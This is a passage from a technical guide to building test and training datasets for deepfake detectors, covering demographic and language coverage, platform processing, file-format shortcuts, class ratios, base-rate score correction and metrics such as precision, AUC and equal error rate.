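Even 87 Black participants are too few for a precise test. The designers reserved a fifth of the people for testing, which would leave about 17 Black participants. With 32 authentic clips each, they would provide 544 clips, but a detector that misclassifies one clip of a person will probably misclassify others of the same person. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of clips by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of clips per person and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on the same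 person. If *ρ* is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, the 544 clips carry about as much information as 53 clips of 53 different people. At a false positive rate of 10%, the margin of error is then about 8 points instead of 2.5. A test set of 500 clips therefore provides much more information if it has five clips from each of 100 people than if it has 50 from each of 10.

### Languages and accents

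Evidence on language is mostly qualitative. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes a "detection equity gap" between what tools can do technically and how useful they are where people most need them. It draws on interviews and on cases from March 2023 to April 2025 handled by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS runs to connect journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. The journalists interviewed outside wealthy countries reported that training data lacked their languages, accents and public figures.

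Language is only one of several obstacles in these cases. In a suspected radio conversation from the Sudanese civil war, the sound frequencies differed from those in the training data, and the detectors gave no conclusive result. Loud music obscured a recording attributed to Georgia's president, and overlapping voices hindered analysis of an alleged call involving an Indian politician. A video said to show the Philippine president taking cocaine was too poor in quality for any tool to assess. Testing detectors on studio recordings in Arabic, Georgian, Hindi and Tagalog would not have revealed any of these four problems.

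*TRIED* gives no error rates, so it can't show how much worse detectors do in any particular language. Multilingual test sets come closer to showing this. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, by Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, describes MAVOS-DD, a set of more than 250 hours in eight languages. Detectors tested on it had persistent trouble with languages and generators absent from their training.

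Major datasets still rely on English. MNW's generated speech uses English transcripts, and Barrington and colleagues restricted DeepSpeak to English because they found no good open-source deepfake engines for other languages. A designer who adds languages should use the same voice generators for each one where possible. If one generator makes all the English fakes and another makes all the Spanish ones, nobody can tell whether a drop in recall comes from the language or the generator. The ratio of authentic to generated speech should also be similar across languages, or a detector could use the language to guess whether a recording is fake.

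### What happens to the file

People rarely see a deepfake exactly as it left the generator. Platforms compress it, and users crop it, add subtitles or apply filters. DeepFake-MIX combines fakes from 26 methods with more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. It also adds simulated watermarks, stickers and scrolling comments to older footage.

Its main result is that a detector with 99% accuracy on a standard dataset reached only 69% on clips from social media. The 69% figure appears in the text and a chart but not in any table. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues report 80% accuracy for detectors trained on FaceForensics++, though this may refer to all of DeepFake-MIX rather than just the social-media clips. A large drop seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

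The paper's tables support another of its main findings, that accuracy falls by 30 points when something covers part of the picture. They show results for four detectors, each trained separately on three datasets. Averaged over watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments and decorative filters, accuracy fell by 15 to 37 points, with a mean of 28. No type of covering was always the worst. With scrolling comments, the detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored only 35% to 53%, while those trained on DeeperForensics still scored about 80%. Including such coverings in the training data raised accuracy on social-media clips by about 5%.

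Yang and colleagues also claim that extreme lighting and head positions reduce accuracy by 15%. The largest loss in their table compared with even lighting is 9.7 percentage points, from 66.4% to 56.7%, which is 15% of the starting value. Some lighting directions made detection easier. Accuracy for the three detectors differed by 9 to 11 points between the best and worst head positions. Lighting and pose are worth varying to some extent, but the evidence for text and stickers is stronger.

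Beauty filters can make authentic people look fake. In the retouching experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 27.1% of unretouched authentic items and 39.3% of those with heavy skin smoothing. Heavy face brightening had a different effect, raising the share of fakes it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. (Yang and colleagues call authentic items "positive", so their "false negatives" are what most researchers call false positives.)

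A large dataset still needs careful design. For a test by Sumsub, an identity-verification company, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 face swaps with only two generators, SimSwap and Inswapper. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, they report that fewer than half of the six detectors they tested reached an AUC above 0.60. That is true for Inswapper, where two did, but for SimSwap exactly half did.

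The source of the photographs mattered more than the choice between SimSwap and Inswapper. One detector's AUC on SimSwap images was 0.988 with faces from one public collection, but 0.490 with celebrity portraits from another. Its AUCs on Inswapper images were almost the same as these. Testing it on swaps from only one of the collections, even half a million of them, would have made it seem either excellent or no better than chance, depending on the collection.

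Pirogov and Artemev then compressed, shrank or sharpened the fakes, but not the authentic photographs, to imitate fraudsters. The best detector's AUC on SimSwap images fell from 0.955 to 0.386 when they shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the shrunken fakes as less likely to be fake than the authentic photographs. Another detector's AUC rose from 0.797 to 0.881 after compression, probably because compression itself marked an image as fake. A test should therefore process authentic and generated items in the same way.

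File format also affects accuracy. In DFBench's *The Image Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025), the top detector on the leaderboard was 90.4% accurate on PNG files, which preserve every pixel, but 81.2% on JPEG files, whose compression alters pixels. Processing doesn't affect all detectors the same way. Yu and colleagues found that cropping raised recall for most purpose-built image detectors but lowered it for most general-purpose AI models that accept images.

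A video competition run by Trapeznikov and colleagues in 2025 is a good model for testing conditions. They used 100 videos from each of 13 generators and, in a separate task, applied 14 kinds of processing, including several types of compression, speed changes and refilming with a webcam. The entrants' detectors did well on unprocessed videos, even from unfamiliar generators, but noticeably worse on processed ones.

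### Allocating 10,000 generated items

Suppose a designer can afford 10,000 generated images for a test and wants to know the detector's recall for each generator to within five points. The number of items needed is:

***n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / 0.05²**

That gives about 140 items if recall *r* is 90%, 250 if it is 80% and 385 if it is 50%. At 250 items each, the budget covers 40 generators.

The designer could choose eight generators from each of five groups: face-swap tools, whole-face generators, open text-to-image models, commercial text-to-image services and tools that edit part of a photograph. Each generator's 250 images then go at random into five conditions, with 50 in each: unchanged, resized and compressed by a platform, cropped as a screenshot, covered with text or stickers, and retouched with a beauty filter. If every image shows one person, and six groups defined by sex and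 skin tone are equally common, the margins of error are:

| Result to report | Number of cells | Images in each | Margin if recall is 80% | Margin if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 40 | 250 | ±5.0 points | ±6.2 points |
| One condition | 5 | 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
| One group of generators in one condition | 25 | 400 | ±3.9 | ±4.9 |
| One sex and skin-tone group | 6 | about 1,667 | ±1.9 | ±2.4 |
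| One generator in one condition | 200 | 50 | ±11.1 | ±13.9 |

The estimates in the last row are too imprecise to compare generators, though they can reveal a collapse in recall. Estimating recall to within five points in all 200 of those cells would take about 77,000 images, assuming 50% recall. Reporting the 25 larger cells and collecting more images only where a small cell's recall looks alarmingly low would take fewer images.

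These margins apply to recall on the 40 chosen generators and assume that each image is a separate test. The designer should therefore limit each source person to about five images, which requires about 2,000 people. At DeepSpeak's rate of $7 each, paying them would cost $14,000. The images should also be different pictures rather than five versions of the same 50, because copies add less information. However, copies measure the effect of a condition more directly, since the picture stays the same.

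Using the same number of fakes from each generator works well for comparing generators, but overall recall still needs to be weighted by each generator's share of the fakes in the intended setting. Measuring gaps in false alarms, like the one *FairReL* found, also requires authentic images.

Designers should keep some generators secret. Trapeznikov and colleagues revealed results for only 6 of their 13 generators during the competition, so entrants could not tune their detectors to the other 7. A designer with 40 generators could similarly withhold 10. Replacing another 10 with newly popular generators every six months would take 2,500 new images each time. The 30 unchanged generators would let developers tell whether a lower score came from the new generators or from a change in the detector.

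## Choosing the authentic material and its share of the training data

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training dataset from the authentic items in it. If the fakes come from an image generator and the authentic pictures from a photo-sharing site, the two classes also differ in file format, size and subject, and the detector could use any of these differences as a shortcut. The designer can remove many of these shortcuts by choosing and processing the authentic items to match the fakes.

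### Learning the file format instead of the forgery

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six common image datasets. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, while almost all the authentic images had been compressed as JPEGs, which leaves a faint pattern of blocks. One dataset stored its authentic images as PNGs too, but most had once been JPEGs, and resaving a JPEG as a PNG doesn't remove the pattern.

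The researchers then ran experiments on one of the six, GenImage, which combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Detectors trained on one generator were almost perfect on new images from the same generator. But when the researchers lightly compressed the generated test images (JPEG quality 95), average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.9%, close to chance. The detectors classified most of the compressed images as authentic, and the one trained on BigGAN classified all of them as authentic.

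Compression could have erased the traces of generation, so Grommelt and colleagues tested its effect on authentic photographs, which contain no such traces. They took photographs of faces stored without compression and compressed them step by step. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as authentic, 94.84% at a quality of 95 and 100% at a quality of 60. The detector must therefore have been treating compression as a sign of authenticity.

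The detector could also use picture size as a shortcut. BigGAN's images measure 128 by 128 pixels, while most of the photographs measure around 450 by 450. The detector resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. The detector trained on BigGAN images recognised most photographs correctly, but not those with a side of only 100 to 150 pixels.

To remove both shortcuts, the researchers kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels. They compressed the generated images, which were 512 by 512 pixels, to the same quality and used equal numbers of photographs and generated images for each subject. This cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one standard network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another.

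Fixing the compression alone had already helped slightly. This surprised the researchers because all eight parts of GenImage have the same JPEG mismatch, so a detector that relies on it should do well on every part. They suggest that the shortcut may have kept detectors from learning more reliable traces of generation. Another possibility is that diffusion models trained on JPEG pictures imitate the JPEG block pattern. The detectors would then have learned to tell real compression from imitated compression, and the imitation may differ between generators.

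Compressing all the training images at random strengths is a common precaution, but only a partial fix. The photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces.

Before training a detector, a designer can check for these shortcuts by giving a simple classifier only each file's format, dimensions, length, size on disk and estimated compression quality. The classifier should do no better than chance at telling authentic files from deepfakes. If it does better, a detector could use the same properties.

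Subject matter needs a separate check. For some of its tests, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses fakes generated from automatic descriptions of authentic images, so both classes show similar subjects. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports AUC separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed authentic images, which can reveal when a detector relies on compression.

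Some differences remain after this matching. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on a web collection called LAION, whereas GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. Grommelt and colleagues recommend using the generator's own training pictures as the authentic class. This works for open models with known training data, but companies rarely disclose what their commercial generators were trained on.

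### Pairing each fake with its original

When a fake is made by altering a recording, its closest authentic match is the original recording. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, tested how much training on such pairs helps. Their detector, GenD, starts from a general image network and adjusts only 0.03% of its parameters.

The researchers drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FaceForensics++. All 40 contained the same authentic videos and the same number of fakes. Every fake in the paired sets shared its background with one of the authentic videos, while no fake in the unpaired sets did.

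The detectors trained on pairs had an average AUC of 0.900 across 14 other datasets, compared with 0.853 for those trained without pairs. Pairing helped on all 14, though by different amounts. The AUC rose from 0.810 to 0.915 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 0.784 to 0.877 on the first version of DeepSpeak, but only from 0.797 to 0.804 on the DeepFake Detection Challenge.

The likely reason is that a detector trained without pairs can memorise scenes. If a certain kitchen appears only in fakes, the detector can learn to treat the kitchen as evidence of forgery. Pairs prevent this by showing the same kitchen in both real and fake videos. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation, because detectors trained without pairs fitted their training data sooner but did worse on validation videos. Yermakov and colleagues saw the same pattern with another image network, and when they trained on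 Celeb-DF v2 or on FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of fakes with sound.

The comparison may understate the benefit, because the unpaired sets contained more distinct scenes. However, the validation videos came from other parts of four of the 14 test datasets, so those four were not entirely new. The average gain on the other ten was still 0.040.

*Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a fake may differ from its original. The researchers used DINOv3, a general image network that turns each picture into a vector, or list of numbers. For 1,416 pairs from DeepSpeak's second version, the vectors for a fake and its original had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After the researchers trained the network to separate each fake from its original, the average fell to 0.38.

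Adding this push raised the average AUC over 17 datasets from 0.913 to 0.924 in the version of Collins and colleagues' detector with the fewest adjustable parameters. They did not compare paired with unpaired data, so their result doesn't measure the benefit of pairing. But the gain is less than a quarter of what Yermakov and colleagues found, which suggests that having pairs in the data matters more than having a special method to use them.

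When a dataset pairs face-swapped videos with their originals, each original should go through the same export as its fake, without the swap. Face-swapping software usually re-encodes the whole video, so the fakes would otherwise have one more round of compression than the originals. Both videos in a pair should be in the same split of the dataset, so that a detector isn't tested on a scene it was trained on. The dataset should also include authentic footage of the person whose face the swap shows, or the detector could learn to treat certain faces as fake.

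A fully generated picture has no original to pair it with, and an authentic picture whose description served as the prompt is only an approximate substitute. Pairing also can't remove a difference that the forgery always creates, such as the nudity in the undressed photographs that Cui and colleagues paired with their originals. A detector trained on pairs can still rely on one generator's fingerprint. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* found that detectors learn properties specific to the method that made the fakes, so a paired dataset still needs fakes from several generators.

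### Authentic items that look fake

Most laboratory fakes are made from ordinary recordings of people talking, which teach a detector little about authentic material that looks unusual. Yermakov and colleagues ranked about 60,000 test videos by the size of GenD's error and looked through the worst 300. One recurring group was authentic videos with added cartoon-like effects. Poor picture quality, black-and-white footage and glasses also seemed to cause errors, and some of the worst mistakes involved Black and Asian people.

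Beauty filters are a more common problem, as the retouching experiment by Yang and colleagues showed. Some filters redraw parts of the face with a generative model, so the dataset's specification has to state how to label filtered items. Without a rule, annotators will disagree about whether a filtered selfie is authentic or generated.

Make-up tutorials are useful for a similar reason. Without any generative model, foundation hides skin texture, contouring changes the apparent shape of the face, and false lashes add sharp edges around the eyes. The face changes a lot in a few minutes while the room, camera and lighting stay the same, so a designer can compare the detector's scores before and after to see how much the make-up alone changes them.

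The organisers of the DeepFake Detection Challenge put deepfake-channel logos only on authentic test videos to expose detectors trained on YouTube data, which the rules forbade. If a training set used the same arrangement, a detector could learn to treat a logo as a sign of authenticity. Logos, filters and heavy make-up should therefore appear at similar rates in authentic and fake training data.

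Intuition is a poor guide to which items will be hard to classify. Dolhansky and colleagues compared the entrants' average log loss, a penalty that grows when a detector is confident and wrong, across the alterations in their test videos. Among the overlaid objects, the flower-crown filter produced the highest loss, although it covers only part of the forehead. The dog filter, which covers the nose and mouth, produced one of the lowest. These averages combine authentic and fake videos, so they don't show whether the crown caused false alarms or missed fakes.

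A designer can also find hard items by running an early version of the detector on a large archive of authentic recordings. Most of the false alarms should go into the training data. The rest should go into a separate test set of difficult authentic items. The detector should also be tested on a random sample of authentic recordings, because the false positive rate on hard items is a poor guide to the rate in normal use.

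### How many fakes datasets contain

After choosing suitable authentic items, the designer has to decide how many to use. Most datasets contain fewer authentic items than fakes. Layton and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets of generated speech, video and images. In 35 of them, at least half of the training items were fake, and in 16 of those 35, about three quarters or more were fake.

Speech datasets are the most imbalanced. Layton and colleagues put the typical share of fakes in these datasets at 88%, but their analysis counts versions of a dataset, and its training and test sets, separately. Counting each dataset once would give a lower average, because 8 of the 19 speech datasets with a known training ratio contain between 50% and 75% fakes.

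For comparison, the researchers examined 15 datasets for detecting computer network intrusions, an older problem in which the harmful events are also rare. Attacks made up less than a quarter of the test data in nine of these datasets, and no more than three quarters in any of them. The researchers liken the task in speech datasets, where fake samples outnumber authentic ones, to having to "find hay in a needlestack".

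Layton and colleagues argue that if a dataset's makers give no base rate, users must assume that the class ratio represents one. But the ratio doesn't always show what the makers believe about the base rate, because it often reflects only how easily a team can produce fakes, as it did in the DeepFake Detection Challenge. The ratio still affects a detector's scores, whether or not anyone intended it to.

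### Retraining detectors at four ratios

Layton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the speech dataset ASVspoof 2021. Its training data contains 22,800 fakes and 2,580 authentic recordings, so about 90% are fake. The researchers kept all the fakes and added authentic speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, until the share of fakes had fallen to 75%, 50% and 25%. They matched the added recordings to the originals in length, number per speaker and ratio of women to men. The ratios imply these training sets:

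| Share of fakes | Fakes | Authentic, from ASVspoof | Authentic, from LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech's share of the authentic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22,800 | 2,580 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 22,800 | 2,580 | 5,020 | 66% |
| 50% | 22,800 | 2,580 | 20,220 | 89% |
| 25% | 22,800 | 2,580 | 65,820 | 96% |

The first experiment tested the retrained detectors on ASVspoof's own evaluation set, which is about 97% fake. Overall performance fell as the authentic share of the training data grew. The detectors raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer fakes.

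The second experiment tested the detectors on almost 150,000 authentic recordings and no fakes. RawNet2, a network that works directly on the sound wave, wrongly flagged 54.40% of the recordings after learning from training data that was 90% fake. It flagged 0.09% when the training data was 25% fake. The other detectors showed the same trend.

Layton and colleagues' results show that a detector's false alarms can change enormously when the authentic part of its training data changes. They conclude that a detector must train on a class ratio similar to the one in its test, but the results don't show that the ratio caused the change.

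### Why the ratio may not explain the result

The all-authentic test drew on four collections: TIMIT, LJSpeech, the World English Bible and LibriSpeech. The researchers had also added LibriSpeech recordings to the training data, and LJSpeech, like LibriSpeech, consists of audiobook readings. As the share of fakes in training fell, the detectors therefore became more familiar with the kind of authentic speech in the test, and nobody can separate the two effects from the totals alone.

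RawNet2 wrongly flags more authentic speech as fake when the recordings are unfamiliar. The original version flagged 36.2% of the authentic speech in ASVspoof's evaluation set, but 54.40% of that in the new test. The detector and threshold were the same, so the 18-point difference must come from the recordings.

According to the paper, the training and test recordings come from different parts of LibriSpeech, which have no speakers in common. But supplementary notes list the test part as the source of the training recordings too. If the notes are right, some recordings may have appeared in both sets. The training set also grew from 25,380 to 91,200 recordings while the number of passes through it stayed the same, so the detectors received over three times as much training.

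A smaller image experiment by the same team avoided one of these problems, because the added authentic pictures and the test pictures came from different collections. Reducing the share of fakes in the training data from 90% to 25% lowered the false alarm rate from 95.6% to 55.5%. This is a large drop, but much smaller than in the speech test, where false alarms nearly disappeared. The difference fits the idea that familiarity explains much of the speech result, although the detector and the medium also differed.

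The fixed threshold of 0.5 is another difficulty, because a detector that trains on more authentic items tends to give lower scores to everything. Fewer items then cross the threshold, even if the detector ranks fakes against authentic items no better than before. Layton and colleagues changed the original RawNet2's results substantially by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, without any retraining. Its false positive rate on the ASVspoof evaluation set fell from 36.2% to 0.99%, and its true positive rate fell from 95.9% to 53%.

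A test without fakes can't show whether retraining made RawNet2 worse at detecting them, since a program that calls every recording authentic would score even better than the retrained model.

Good ranking does not guarantee good decisions in finished products either. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial, general-purpose and open-source models on 79 fake images and 21 authentic ones. Some models ranked the images well but made poor decisions at the default threshold of 0.5.

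A detector can rank real and fake items well even when most of its training data is fake. GenD's full training set was 80% fake, yet its three versions had average AUCs of 0.912 to 0.916 on the 14 other datasets.

A cleaner speech experiment would change the ratio without changing the source or the amount of data. ASVspoof has enough recordings for two training sets of 3,440 items each. One could contain 860 fakes and 2,580 authentic recordings (25% fakes), and the other 3,096 fakes and 344 authentic recordings (90% fakes). A second pair with the same counts, but with authentic speech from LibriSpeech, would show the effect of the source. The test should include fakes and report the AUC and error rates, with a separate false positive rate for each collection of authentic speech.

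### Resampling, weights and focal loss

Layton and colleagues mention resampling and data augmentation as remedies for imbalance but don't test either. Their simplest recommendation is to collect more authentic media. This is the only remedy here that gives the detector new information about authentic material, since the others change how heavily training uses the items already in the dataset. It should therefore come first when false alarms are the main problem.

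The training set of the DeepFake Detection Challenge has 100,000 fakes and 19,154 authentic clips. A designer could balance it by resampling, either discarding about 81% of the fakes or showing each authentic clip about 5.2 times as often as each fake. Discarding fakes reduces variety, and repeating authentic clips makes it easier for the detector to memorise them. It is better to use all the authentic clips in every pass and draw a new random set of fakes each time, so that the detector sees most of the fakes over several passes.

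Resampling helps most when the rare class hardly appears in each training step. Networks learn from small batches, and a random batch of 32 clips from this dataset contains only about five authentic ones. With paired data, the designer can draw each original together with one of its fakes, as Collins and colleagues did. Every batch is then half authentic, however many fakes each original has.

**Class weights.** The designer can multiply the penalty for errors on authentic clips by 5.2 instead of repeating the clips. On average, this has the same effect on training. Weighting is convenient when the sampling is hard to change, but it makes training steps less steady because the few authentic clips in each batch have a large influence. Weights also lose their effect once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, since the errors they multiply are close to zero.

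**Focal loss.** This method reduces the penalty for items that the detector already handles well. If *q* is the score that the detector gives to the correct class, the usual penalty is −ln *q*, and focal loss changes it to:

**−(1 − *q*)^*γ* × ln *q***

The designer chooses *γ*, often 2. At that value, an easy item with *q* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual penalty, while a harder one with *q* = 0.5 keeps 25%. Focal loss is therefore most useful when a dataset has plenty of authentic items but most of them are easy, such as when thousands of plain interviews outweigh a few hundred make-up tutorials. It doesn't correct the class ratio by itself. It can also do harm when labels are unreliable, because a mislabelled item looks like a very hard one and keeps most of its penalty.

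### Correcting scores after training

If a detector ranks items well but its scores reflect the wrong share of fakes, the designer can correct the scores without retraining. The correction uses odds, the probability that an item is fake divided by the probability that it is authentic. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90 / 0.10, or 9.

Let *s* be the detector's score, *a* the share of fakes in its training data and *b* the base rate where people will use it. Let *L* be the strength of the evidence in the item itself, meaning how many times more likely such an item is among fakes than among authentic items. If the score is an accurate probability for the training data, Bayes' rule gives:

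*s* / (1 − *s*) = *L* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = ln *L* + ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

The evidence *L* stays the same in the new setting, but *b* replaces *a*. The designer therefore subtracts the term for the training data and adds the one for the new setting:

**corrected log-odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) − ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) + ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))**

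Suppose a detector trained on 83.9% fakes gives a clip a score of 0.90, and 1% of clips in the new setting are fake. The corrected log-odds are 2.197 − 1.651 − 4.595 = −4.049, so the probability that the clip is fake is about 1.7%.

The score looked convincing mainly because most of the training clips were fake. A clip about which the detector had learned nothing would already score 0.839. The evidence in this one, *L*, is only 9 / 5.21, or about 1.7, so such a clip is less than twice as likely among fakes as among authentic clips. Higher scores carry much stronger evidence:

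| Score after training on 83.9% fakes | Probability of a fake if 50% are fake | If 10% are fake | If 1% are fake | If 0.1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 95.0% | 67.9% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 65.9% | 16.1% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the clips, so the AUC stays the same. With a single base rate, the correction has the same effect as moving the threshold. If 1% of clips are fake, a clip needs an original score of about 0.998 before it is more likely to be fake than authentic. A service willing to check 20 false alarms to catch one more fake could set the threshold at about 0.963.

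The formula assumes that only the ratio of fake to authentic items has changed and that the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. Both assumptions often fail. If the new setting has unfamiliar generators or different compression, *L* has changed too, and the formula can't correct for that. Neural networks are also often overconfident, so the designer can first calibrate the scores on labelled items that the detector hasn't trained on. This means stretching and shifting the log-odds so that, for example, about 90% of the items with a score of 0.90 are fake. After calibration, *a* must be the share of fakes in the calibration data, not the training data.

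Resampling and class weights also change the value of *a*. If every training batch had equal numbers of real and fake items, the correct value is 0.5, even if 83.9% of the dataset was fake. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.90 then means an 8.3% probability that the item is fake, rather than the 1.7% obtained with *a* = 0.839. Focal loss distorts scores in a way that no single value of *a* can correct, so those scores need calibration first. Anyone who releases a trained detector should therefore state the class ratio of its training data and any resampling, weights or calibration used.

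## Scoring a detector for settings where generated content is rare

Correcting a detector's score for the base rate shows how likely one item is to be fake. Anyone who acts on the detector's alarms also needs to know its precision, the share of flagged items that are fake.

### From error rates to precision

With *p* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate, correct alarms again make up *t* × *p* of all items and false alarms *f* × (1 − *p*). Bayes' rule divides the correct alarms by all the alarms:

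**precision = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))**

Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of authentic items. If half of all items are fake, its precision is 98.9%. If one item in a thousand is fake, a million items include 1,000 fakes, of which it catches 900, and 999,000 authentic items, of which it flags 9,990. Its precision is then 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. The table also gives accuracy and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

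| Base rate | Correct alarms per million items | False alarms per million items | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 99.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 99.0% | 0.002 |
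| One in a million | about 1 | about 10,000 | 0.009% | 99.0% | 0.0002 |

When fakes are rare, lowering a detector's false positive rate raises precision far more than catching more fakes does. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) show that at a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Raising recall to 100% instead would lift precision only to 9.1%.

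The reason is easier to see if the formula compares correct alarms with false ones:

**correct alarms per false alarm = (*t* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)**

The detector affects this number only through the ratio *t* / *f*. Recall can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 90% of fakes can raise the ratio much further only by lowering *f*. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble of several. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%. The ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high, and the precision figures imply that it catches only about 6% more fakes.

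A precision of 8.3% means about eleven false alarms for every fake caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Ho and colleagues point out that it may be tolerable if each alarm leads to a phone call before a large bank transfer, but not if the alarm blocks an ordinary call.

They also suggest checking only the interactions where a fake could do serious damage, which raises the base rate among the items checked. Suppose one call in a thousand is fake, every fake caller asks for a transfer, and 5% of all callers do. Then 2% of the calls that ask for a transfer are fake, and the same detector's precision rises from 8.3% to 65%.

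### Metrics that change with the base rate

Precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on the mix of items in the test. Accuracy can rise even as the alarms become useless, as it does in the table, because most items are authentic and the detector passes most of those. At a base rate of 1%, a program that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, which is higher than the detector's accuracy.

When most of a test set is fake, a detector's accuracy should be compared with that of a program that calls everything fake. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Detection*, tested seven detectors on several datasets. One, MetricLearning, called practically every video fake at its fixed threshold. It scored 80.0% accuracy on FaceForensics++, where 80% of the test videos were fake, and 65.6% on Celeb-DF, where 66% were. On two test sets with no authentic videos, it scored 100%.

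Deshmukh and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own image test, where 79 of the 100 images are fake. A detector that called every image fake would have an F1 of 0.88, and two open-source models recognised almost none of the authentic images. They therefore rank models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of correct and incorrect answers in both classes. A detector can't score well on it by calling everything fake, but the coefficient also changes with the base rate. For the detector in the table, it is 0.89 at a base rate of 50% and 0.27 at 0.1%.

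Precision-recall curves have the same limitation. Layton and colleagues note that 97% of the recordings in the ASVspoof 2021 evaluation set are fake, so random guessing gives 97% precision. A perfect detector could raise that by only three percentage points.

### Metrics that don't

The true positive rate depends only on the fakes in a test, and the false positive rate only on the authentic items. Any metric built from these two rates alone, such as AUC or the equal error rate, therefore stays the same when the proportion of fakes changes. Wang, Liao and colleagues confirmed this by drawing thousands of random samples from 5,368 videos. The average AUC was about the same for balanced and unbalanced samples, while accuracy shifted.

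AUC is a fair way to compare detectors on test sets with different class ratios, but users can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect. It also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, although a platform might not tolerate anything above 1%. The part of the curve with false positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, give both kinds of figure for a commercial detector from BitMind, the company they work for. These are some of their results:

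| Test material | AUC | Recall at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Images from Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.915 | 58.0% |
| Videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.822 | 23.6% |
| Images subtly altered to fool detectors | 0.894 | 43.6% |
| Face swaps made for Sumsub, including compressed and shrunken ones | 0.872 | 53.2% |

The AUC was higher on the altered images than on the Sumsub face swaps, but recall was almost ten points lower. Despite an AUC of 0.822 on the videos, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch fewer than a quarter of the fake videos. If 1% of videos were fake, about four in five alarms would be false.

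### The trouble with the equal error rate

Speech researchers rely heavily on the equal error rate. Layton and colleagues found that about 90% of speech deepfake datasets use it and about half use no other metric. *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) defends it as more objective than accuracy on unbalanced test sets. That is true, since a detector that calls everything fake is 80% accurate on a test set that is 80% fake. But the equal error rate also has two problems.

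The equal error rate describes a detector only at the threshold where its two error rates are equal, and few users would choose that threshold. *t-DCF* (2018) called the metric ill-suited to telephone banking, where nearly all callers are genuine. *ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that international standards for biometric testing had deprecated it, but still used it to score that year's deepfake task.

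The other problem is that researchers use the test labels to find this threshold. A bank doesn't have labels for its incoming calls, so it has to fix a threshold in advance. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a speech detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on data like its training data and kept the threshold from that test. At that threshold, on a different collection, In-the-Wild, the detector missed only 0.3% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech. The equal error rate on that collection was 11.2%, which suggests a mediocre but usable detector.

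Zhou and Wang also prove that the equal error rate can't reflect some real improvements, because any correction that keeps the scores in the same order, like the one for the base rate, leaves it unchanged. One such correction cut the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%, while the equal error rate stayed at 11.18%.

That correction was fragile, however, because it treated the quarter of recordings with the most authentic-looking scores as authentic and the quarter with the most fake-looking scores as fake. On a second collection, where 96% of recordings were fake, the corrected detector accepted every fake.

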